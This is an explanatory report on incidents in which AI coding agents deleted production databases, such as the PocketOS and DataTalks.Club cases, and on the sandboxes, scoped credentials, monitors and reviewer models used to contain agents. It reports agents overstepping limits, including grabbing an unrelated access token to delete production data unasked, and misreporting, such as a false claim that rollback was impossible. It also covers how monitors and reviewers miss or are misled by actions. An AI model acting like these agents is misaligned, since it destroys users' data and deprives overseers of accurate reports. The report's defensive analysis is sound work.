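The fullest account of the four comes from Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering and machine learning. He was already familiar with Terraform, the tool that deleted his database. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that his courses cover it.

Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. It keeps a state file, which lists the real servers, networks and databases it manages. If the file is missing, Terraform treats the infrastructure as if it did not exist. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on the list.

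Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

Grigorev had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the evening of 26 February, the tool started to build a second copy of everything. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

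The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. It then reported that it could not finish the deletion one item at a time and would use "terraform destroy" instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to him because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the command run. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with its automatic snapshots and two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

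The small setup mistake on a new laptop that Fortune (2026) gives as the root cause explains only part of what happened. The missing state file explains why Terraform created duplicates, but the deletion happened after the file was back in place.

It is also unclear how far Grigorev had authorised the deletion. He had permitted the agent to delete only duplicates, so the deletion went beyond his instructions, but he saw which command the agent was about to use and didn't object. Among Anthropic's four causes, this looks like a misjudged blast radius. Grigorev misjudged it too, so he would probably have approved the command if he had been shown another permission prompt.

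Recovery took about 24 hours. Around midnight Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added roughly 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff confirmed that the database and all its snapshots were gone from his account, but they found one snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. He had been planning for permanent loss until they restored it the following night. One table in the restored database held 1,943,200 rows.

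Grigorev no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands. An agent can generate a plan, but he reviews it and runs it himself. He moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and made backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that the backup works.

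### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential that did not match.

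The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. With a single call, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds and that the backups were in the same volume.

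Reports give different dates for the deletion. One article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane posted his account that Saturday and said the deletion happened the previous afternoon, so 24 April is almost certainly right. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives that date.

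Rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The three-month gap described in Crane's original post was therefore temporary, although his customers' Saturday was still disrupted.

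*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version, which confirms the main facts. It adds that a volume deleted through Railway's website remained recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

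Railway staff knew before the PocketOS incident that the recovery window applied only to deletions made on the website. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API call on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), adding that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed, including some restricted to one project or environment, though he concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging could not have affected production. But Abdelwahab does not describe any ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains,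 so a token for production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

They also differ on backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and that the customer's own backups only looked unavailable after the deletion. He doesn't make clear which copy the team used.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own agent as a safer option because it holds destructive operations for the user to review. A customer, johanstivenrengifo, disputes this in a support post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, writing that the agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has verified that report.

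Crane had relied on Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands and on rules in his own project. ABC News, which published Leib's article, asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply from either.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked this, and had "violated every principle" it was given. The reply became the most famous part of the incident, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

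A language model explains its actions the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text it has received. Here that text included a record of the database's deletion and a request for an explanation, so an apology listing broken rules was likely whatever had led to the deletion. Live Science adds that AI systems may produce apologetic language to appease a user. Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies so heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

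Some of the confession can be checked against the rules file, the token's location and the session log, which Crane shows in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. These are better evidence than the confession, even though ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and has an interest in the story. They establish that the agent had been given rules against guessing and destructive commands, but they can't establish that it "guessed" in any meaningful sense. ServiceNow's interviewer asked whether the confession came from the original session or a new one, but the written article doesn't give Crane's answer. In a new session, the model would have been interpreting a log much as an outsider would.

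The agent may have overstated its guilt in the confession. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands, which alter a project's code history, so read literally it does not cover a storage volume.

The Replit agent's claim about rollback is a reason to be cautious about what agents say after an incident, because Lemkin could test it and it was false. The statement in the DataTalks.Club case is more informative. Before running "terraform destroy", the agent wrote that the command would be cleaner. The model produced its next action from text that included that sentence, so the sentence could have influenced the action, whereas an explanation written afterwards could not. It still may not have been the full reason.

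### Agent error or access error?

Amazon's spokesperson called the Kiro incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue." SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) similarly says that in the PocketOS incident and three others, each agent did what it was built to do and everything around it failed. But in two of these four incidents, outsiders manipulated the AI system, which is a different problem from an agent deleting a database unprompted.

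The best argument for blaming access is that a company can restrict a token today and be fairly sure of the result, but it can't be sure that a model will follow an instruction. If the PocketOS agent had found only a staging token, it would have deleted only a test database. If the Replit agent had been unable to reach live data, Lemkin's code freeze probably wouldn't have made the news.

However, broad access explains only why the damage was possible, not why the agent used that access. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a competent engineer with the same access would have done the same thing.

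An engineer who had been told eleven times to change nothing would surely not have run destructive commands on the database, as Replit's agent did. Few engineers would have responded to a mismatched credential in staging as the PocketOS agent did, by taking a token from an unrelated file and deleting a volume without checking what was on it. At DataTalks.Club, a competent engineer was watching and found the command reasonable. The shared setup and the confusion over state files explain most of what happened there, though the agent had made matters worse by switching the files. For Kiro, the public evidence is too thin to say whether an engineer would have done the same.

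Amazon also argues that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", as GeekWire quotes it. That is true, but how often it happens matters more in practice. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle the matter, Amazon would have to compare how often people and agents with the same permissions cause outages. Abdelwahab gives some reasons to expect a difference. Agents work faster than people, take more steps, and act on an interpretation of the task that can drift from what the user meant.

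Only Grigorev mainly blames himself. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames the engineer's role. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, but conceded that the API lacked a delay. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, although his company had stored the token in a file the agent could read.

The Replit and PocketOS incidents seem to have required both excessive access and an agent that went beyond its instructions. Restricting access is the better first remedy because it works whatever the agent does. But a company that records every such incident only as an access problem won't learn how often its agents go beyond their instructions, which it needs to know to decide how much access to give them.

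### Which controls were missing

All three owners were lucky to get their databases back, because none had arranged a recovery that they knew would work. Lemkin had to disregard the agent's claim that rollback was impossible. Grigorev depended on a snapshot he could not see, and Crane depended on copies that only Railway could restore.

The table compares five controls, which the next section explains. Several entries are inferences from the accounts above, and the Kiro column is the least certain.

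| Control | Replit | Kiro | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Missing: test and live versions shared a database | Unknown | Missing: two projects shared one Terraform setup | Present, but the token worked in both |
| Scoped credentials | Missing | Missing: the role was broader than expected | Missing: the agent could delete all production infrastructure | Missing: the token covered the whole account |
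| Confirmation of deletion | Missing | Unclear: Kiro asks by default, but one source says nobody intervened | Missing: the command ran with automatic approval | Missing in the API |
| Independent backups | Unclear, but a rollback was possible | Unknown | Missing on the owner's side; AWS had a copy | Only a three-month-old copy on the owner's side; Railway had newer ones |
| Second approver | Missing | Apparently missing; Amazon later required peer review | Missing: Grigorev alone let the command run | Missing |

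## Which limits hold whatever the agent decides?

Fixed limits depend on things software can check, such as a file path or a token, rather than on a model's judgement, so they only roughly match what the user authorised. The operating system enforces some of these limits, and the program that runs the agent or a cloud provider's server enforces others.

### Sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox limits shell commands' access to files and the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, the operating system by default lets a command write only to the agent's working folder and its subfolders. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved domains. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits.

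The file limit and the network limit depend on each other. An agent that had read a private key could send it anywhere if its network access were not limited, and an agent without the file limit could alter the system to restore its network access.

The default settings restrict writing more than reading. A command can read almost any file on the computer, so the default sandbox would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from finding a token in an unrelated file. Users can prevent this by denying access to everything in their home folder except the project.

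The proxy allows anything sent to an approved domain, because it checks only the domain name and doesn't read encrypted traffic. If a code-hosting site is approved, the proxy can't distinguish downloading code from publishing it. Similarly, the sandbox would allow an agent to delete invoices kept in the project folder.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and an agent that controls the screen works on the user's real desktop. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless someone has turned on the setting that makes it stop instead.

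Codex has a similar sandbox with three modes: read-only, workspace-write (the default for local work) and full access (OpenAI, *Sandbox*). A separate approval policy determines what happens when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's administrators rule out full access, allow the domains they expect Codex to need, block a public text-sharing site and require approval for unfamiliar destinations. Employees can't override these requirements.

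### Rules about files and commands

Codex users can set finer limits with permission profiles, which mark each path as "read", "write" or "deny". In an example from OpenAI's *Permissions*, the agent can write to the project folder, can only read one settings folder, and can't read files ending in ".env", where developers often keep passwords. A rule for a specific path overrides a rule for a broader one, and "deny" takes precedence if two rules name the same path. The standard workspace profile also protects the project's ".codex" folder, which can hold Codex's settings, so that the agent can't loosen its limits by editing those settings.

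The operating system enforces these rules for shell commands based on a file's location, regardless of its contents. It therefore blocks a harmless typo correction in a protected file just as it blocks a harmful change. If someone copies a password from a ".env" file into ordinary notes, the agent can read it there.

The program that runs the agent enforces command rules, which match the beginning of a command. OpenAI lets Codex run "kubectl get", which lists what is running on a cluster of machines, without allowing "kubectl delete". If the person writing the rules forgets to list a command, it is blocked or needs approval when the rules list what is allowed, but it runs when they list only what is denied.

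The beginning of a command often reveals little about its effects. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise prefixes such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests, instead of blanket exceptions like the one for "python". Even the "cargo test" rule doesn't control what the tests contain.

### Limits on the server

The server that receives an agent's requests can enforce limits of its own, and changing the agent's settings doesn't affect them.

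**Scoped and short-lived credentials.** The service that issues a token records what the token permits and when it expires, and the server checks each request against that record. Expiry limits the use of a token that someone finds later, but it does little against a fast mistake like the PocketOS deletion. Scope also can't restrict a token to the user's purpose. A token that permits deleting staging volumes works on any of them, including those the user didn't mean to delete.

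A company can keep its production systems in a **separate cloud account**. The provider then rejects credentials from other accounts unless someone has granted them access, so a testing token is unlikely to work in production by accident. This separation doesn't restrict an agent that has to work in production, so that agent needs narrower permissions within the account.

**Deletion delays** keep a volume's data for a fixed period after the storage service marks it as deleted, such as 48 hours at Railway. They don't keep the service that depends on the data running, and someone has to notice the mistake before the period ends. They also don't protect against data being overwritten or leaked.

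**Approval by a second person.** The system that would carry out the action waits until an account other than the one that requested it approves. The system can check which account approved the action, but not whether the account's owner understood the request. If the agent has its own account, the system may count the user who started the agent as the second person, in which case only one human has reviewed the action.

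### One deletion with two different tokens

Suppose an agent is repairing the staging environment of an online shop. It concludes that a storage volume is faulty and asks the hosting company's server to delete it, but the identifier it sends belongs to a production volume. The agent runs in a sandbox that allows connections to the hosting company because the agent needs them to update staging.

| Layer | Token for staging only | Token for both environments |
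|---|---|---|
| Command rules | Pass: no rule covers this command | Pass |
| Sandbox file limits | Pass: the command changes no local file | Pass |
| Network proxy | Pass: the domain is on the allowlist | Pass |
| Hosting company's permission check | **Refuses** | Pass |
| Deletion delay, if there is one | Not reached | Keeps the data for a fixed period |
| What the agent sees | An error: the token has no access to this volume | A message that the deletion succeeded |

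In the first case, the program running the agent adds the server's error to the model's input. The agent might then check the identifier or ask the user. It might also look for another token, as the PocketOS agent did. The scoped token therefore protects production only if the agent can't read a broader one.

In the second case, the agent sees the same message it would have seen after deleting a staging volume, so it has no sign that anything has gone wrong and may report that it has fixed the fault. Without a deletion delay, the shop needs a backup to recover the data.

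The sandbox and proxy worked as designed in both cases, but neither had information about which environment the volume belonged to. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a control program that looks up the real state of the cloud system before executing a model's proposal. The prototype prevented every unsafe execution in the paper's own benchmark and added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

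### What a monitor can enforce in theory

Computer scientists worked out what such controls can achieve long before language models existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If *P* is the set of runs that obey the rule, σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first *i* steps, then:

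σ ∉ P ⇒ there is some *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

A monitor can enforce the rule "send nothing after reading a file". It needs to record only whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program at the first attempt to send something afterwards.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule that nobody waits forever to use a shared resource. However long a user has waited, access might come at the next step, so the monitor can never determine that the program has broken the rule. Adding a maximum waiting time makes the rule a safety property.

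A ban on leaking secrets is even harder to enforce. A message depends on a secret if the program would have sent something different had the secret been different, but a monitor observes only one run. Designers therefore substitute a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. One such rule is "send nothing after reading a file", though it would also block many harmless messages.

Schneider connects this to least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated in 1975. Rules written in terms of files and processes only coarsely define the minimum access a task needs, but rules that refer to what an application is doing can define it more precisely.

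Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as halt the program. In their example, customers must pay for any apples they take but can do the two in either order. If a customer takes the apples first, a monitor that can only halt must either allow it, in which case the customer may never pay, or halt, which may stop an honest purchase. An edit automaton holds back the taking until the customer pays, then lets both actions through.

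For runs that eventually end, edit automata can enforce any rule about individual runs, because the monitor can hold back every action until the sequence complies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proves that they can still enforce more than safety properties when programs may run forever.

AI agents benefit less from this than most programs do. An agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can propose the next, so holding a call back stalls the agent. Ligatti and colleagues recognised that interactive programs in general have this problem. If a monitor must release each permitted action before the program can continue, and nothing else restricts what the program might do, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties.

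They also list conditions outside the mathematics. The monitor must observe the relevant actions, be able to stop them and be protected from the program it monitors. The rule must not depend on facts hidden from the monitor. That last condition is a serious problem for authorisation, which often depends on what the user meant.

### Irreversible actions and fallible judges

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. In the paper, a gate has to allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect. If the gate has reliable facts, it can enforce safety properties that fit within its memory, such as a daily limit on transfers to each recipient or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

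Ray's gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It can't reverse a payment once the money has gone, but blocking the payment would disrupt a run in which the confirmation was about to follow. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation came, so Ray's gate is strictly weaker than an edit automaton.

Many useful rules also rest on a judgement that may be wrong. For example, a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs something to recognise personal information. Ray shows that, for any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, and that combining judges that use the same information cannot lower that minimum.

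The chance of at least one miss also grows with repeated attempts. If a judge independently misses 5% of forbidden actions and an agent attempts 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A server that correctly checks a token's scope would refuse all 20.

A company can set the judge's threshold using known violations, which gives a statistical bound on the judge's miss rate if future violations resemble them. Meeting that bound can mean blocking many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 5%, the procedure made every judge block everything, partly because each calibration used only about half of the 35 violations, too few to certify such a low rate. With a 10% target, one of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

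Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. An agent may stop after a refusal or try a different forbidden action, and recordings made without a gate can't show which. Ray therefore ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without that gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

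### Writing rules in AgentSpec

Engineers need a way to write rules that software can apply. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
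  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it pauses the agent and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider isn't a fixed limit, because the model then decides again.

The difficult part of the example is the test "is_to_family_member", which AgentSpec doesn't supply. A developer or a language model has to write it, perhaps by comparing the recipient with a list of account numbers. If it uses such a list, the rule can fail when the list is wrong or incomplete.

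Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. But they wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks the test covered, so the result is better evidence that the language can express suitable rules than that the rules catch unforeseen dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a sample of the cases, those rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

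Some of AgentSpec's rules were too broad. In one category, they flagged 24 programs for the way they loaded stored data, and the researchers judged all 24 harmless. But in a test with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task and reduced success on safe tasks only slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

Large sets of rules can be hard to check. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it would ever block anything. Simpler rule languages that still allow spending caps, quotas and revocation avoid this problem.

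### Actions that never reach a control

A rule has no effect on an action that bypasses the software enforcing it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure this. It identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a web request to a tool, a shell command or a job scheduled for later. It compares eight designs, from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core part of the operating system that handles programs' access to files and networks.

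In theory, a basic gateway, which sits between the agent and its online tools, is guaranteed to check only one of the 15 paths. Permission checks inside the agent's own program cover five, and the kernel could cover 13. Five paths bypass every design that covers less than the kernel, so combining those designs would still leave these five unchecked. However, the kernel has less information about each action. It can record that a process opened a file, but not which tool call or conversation led to it.

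To test real products, Toyoda and colleagues replay 15 fixed actions without a model and compare each control's log with an independent recording from the kernel. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, which passed through parts of the kernel it did not monitor. A gateway combined with the agent's own permission checks examined all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included file writes and direct network connections.

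These results can't confirm the figure of 13 out of 15, because the 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths. They also don't show how well sandboxes such as those in Claude Code and Codex work, since the design that relied on the agent's own permissions had no sandbox. "Checked" means only that an action reached a control, not that the control made the right decision. The method is still useful to buyers, who can ask vendors what share of an agent's actions their product checks at all.

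### Do strict limits make users switch them off?

Strict limits can cause many interruptions. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. At that rate, the ten overnight agents from the first section would produce about 1,040 approval requests by morning.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts with a program such as Python.

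Broad exceptions are common, though it isn't clear whether those two percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a sweeping one. If they refer only to users who had written a rule, about 24% of all active users had written a sweeping one.

Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. It found that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who removed all the checks with people who may have permanently approved one routine command.

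Besides the blanket Python rules mentioned earlier, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file at OpenAI that permanently allowed a command for starting Codex with its protections switched off.

Both companies published these figures while promoting models that review actions as an alternative to prompts, but they are still good evidence that frequent prompts backfire. They are weaker evidence against fixed limits in general. A staging-only token, for example, takes some time to set up, but it doesn't interrupt anyone until the agent tries to use it outside staging.

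Companies can reduce interruptions without removing the limits. OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests to allow the specific folders and commands they need. A reviewing model can also handle the remaining requests, which changes who approves exceptions but not the sandbox's boundaries. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but those rules apply again when the user leaves that mode.

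An employer can lock the settings on company machines, as OpenAI does. People who run agents on their own laptops can turn the sandbox off, but that won't make a staging-only token work in production.

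## How does a reviewing model decide whether to block an action?

An access token that works only in staging blocks every production deletion, including one the user asked for. A reviewing model can allow the deletions a user asked for and block others because it reads what the user wrote as well as the command. But it also makes mistakes that a permission check does not. The two best-documented reviewers are Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review.

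According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which describes the version current on 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default. Scripted runs still start with manual approval.

### Which actions reach auto mode's reviewer

Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers.

The first group contains tools that can't change anything, such as file readers and text search. It also includes anything the user's own narrow rules allow, such as one test command. These calls run immediately. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a destructive option its writer didn't foresee. A stricter setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, which delays each one.

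The second tier covers the agent's changes to project files with Claude Code's file tools. These skip review because the user can inspect them through version control, which records successive states of a codebase. That helps only if the project uses version control and the user has saved a recent state. Changes to a few protected paths, including Claude Code's own configuration, still go to the reviewer.

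Everything else falls into the third tier and goes to the reviewer. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project.

### Two stages and four kinds of rule

The reviewer is a Claude model that Anthropic calls a classifier. In March 2026 it was Sonnet 4.6. By September the default was Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

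Anthropic's reviewing model has a fast first stage that produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, without reasoning. An action runs if the answer is no. Otherwise, a second stage receives the same input, except that the final instruction is now to reason before deciding. Because the rest of the input is identical, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation. Most actions pass the first stage, so the model reasons only about the rest.

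Part of the reviewer's prompt is the same for every user. It tells the reviewer to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. The reviewer must treat a chain of commands as one action and, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, evaluate the script's contents. Users can edit the rest of the prompt, which describes their trusted systems, the block rules and the exceptions.

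Anthropic applies the rules in this order:

1. **Hard denials** block an action whatever the user has said. The only built-in one covers data exfiltration.
2. **Soft denials** block other dangerous actions, such as a force-push, which overwrites a shared copy of the code's history.
3. **Exceptions** lift a soft denial in routine cases, such as installing packages that the project already lists.
4. **Explicit user intent** lifts any remaining soft denial, but only if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action.

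Suppose the user asks the agent to "clean up the repo" and the agent proposes a force-push. The command falls under a soft denial, not a hard one, and no exception applies. The request is too general to count as explicit intent, so the reviewer should block the command. The reviewer should allow it if the user wrote "force-push this branch".

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should block deployments until a later message lifts the limit. The agent can't lift it by concluding that the review has happened. In the Replit incident, a separate reviewer like this would have checked the agent's actions against Lemkin's code freeze. But the reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation each time instead of reading them from stored rules, so a limit can vanish when Claude Code condenses a long session and drops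 the message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces before the reviewer is involved.

### What auto mode hides from its reviewer

Anthropic chose to give the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results, after comparing this design with two alternatives. When the reviewer also received the prose and tool results, it did worse on the overreach test set. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the verdict. When the reviewer received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic has since added the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, to the reviewer's input and removed read-only lookups.

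As a result, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent might have found the name in a listing or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback because hidden instructions in a tool result can't reach the reviewer directly.

A later rule covers cases where an agent proposes to delete a whole folder but gives its location as a variable set by an earlier command. The reviewer can't see the variable's value, so Anthropic has it block the deletion until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it.

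The agent itself still has to read tool results, so it remains exposed to prompt injection. A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans each result first. If something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe leaves the content in place but adds a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request. To succeed, an attack would have to avoid detection by the probe, redirect the agent and produce a tool call that the reviewer accepts. Anthropic considers this much harder than getting past either layer alone.

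### Checks when one agent delegates to another

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, and give each part of the task. The main agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's transcript, which can mislead the reviewer. For example, a user might ask why a test is slow, and the main agent might tell a subagent to delete the test database and rebuild it. A reviewer that read only the subagent's transcript would find a clear order to delete the database, although the user had only asked a question.

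Auto mode checks the main agent's instruction to a subagent before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still compare the instruction with the user's words. The reviewer then examines the subagent's actions under the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its full action history, because something the subagent read might have redirected it partway. If this last check raises a concern, the main agent receives the results with a security warning.

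In March, Anthropic described a check on the instructions an agent gives when it delegates work to a subagent. But according to its later documentation, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 did not evaluate those instructions before the subagent started. Newer versions also review the messages that agents send each other.

### Auto-review and the edge of the sandbox

Codex runs most actions inside its sandbox without review. Auto-review checks requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as a shell command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. It also checks some calls to outside services and the agent's first visit to a website. Codex still asks the user directly before taking control of a desktop application.

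The reviewer is a second Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort when Trębacz and colleagues described it in April 2026. They separate the roles because OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish tasks, which pushes it towards treating approval requests as obstacles. A reviewer with a narrow job is also easier to test and improve.

It considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out how risk affects the decision:

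- **Low or medium risk:** the action can go ahead if the policy allows it.
- **High risk:** the user must have authorised the action sufficiently, and no deny rule may match.
- **Critical risk:** the policy denies the action.

If the review crashes, times out or produces an unreadable answer, the action does not run.

The two companies therefore treat the user's permission similarly. It can justify many dangerous actions, but as long as the reviewer makes the decision, some actions stay blocked whatever the user permits. The reviewers differ more in the information they receive.

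| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Results of tool calls | No, with a few exceptions | Yes, where relevant |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Actions that skip review | Reads, most project edits, commands under narrow allow rules | Everything the sandbox permits |

OpenAI's reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

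In the invoice example from the first section, auto mode's reviewer would receive the deletion command but not the folder listing. In Codex, the outcome would depend on where the shared drive is. If it is inside a folder where Codex may write, the sandbox would probably allow the deletion without review. Otherwise, the reviewer would receive the command and possibly the listing, and could notice the invoices.

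Tool results give the reviewer useful facts, but may also expose it to text written by an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands in some cases, but they don't attribute these cases to any one part of its input.

### The developers' own accuracy figures

Anthropic published results for the fast stage alone and for both stages together:

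| Test set | Measure | Fast stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the fast first stage flags, so it can release actions but can't catch any that the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false blocks. But of the 52 overreaching actions, it also released roughly five that the first stage had correctly flagged, which was more than half of all the overreaching actions that got through.

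The synthetic attempts included sending sensitive data to outside addresses and pushing code to untrusted destinations. Many were disguised, but the reviewer still caught a larger share of them than of the real overreaching actions. This may be because a command that sends out a password looks wrong whatever the user said, while deleting a branch can be fine or disastrous depending on the request.

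Trębacz and colleagues report Auto-review's recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denied. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases of overreach, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It was 99.3% on the narrower set of synthetic prompt injections discussed earlier, and 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test made up of whole trajectories. In that test, a trajectory counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than identifying the harmful one.

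In another test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved in March 2026. The other 0.9% look like false blocks, but since people approve most prompts, some may have been actions the user should have refused.

In the 10,000-action snapshot described earlier, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three, a factor of 240. OpenAI estimates a factor of about 200.

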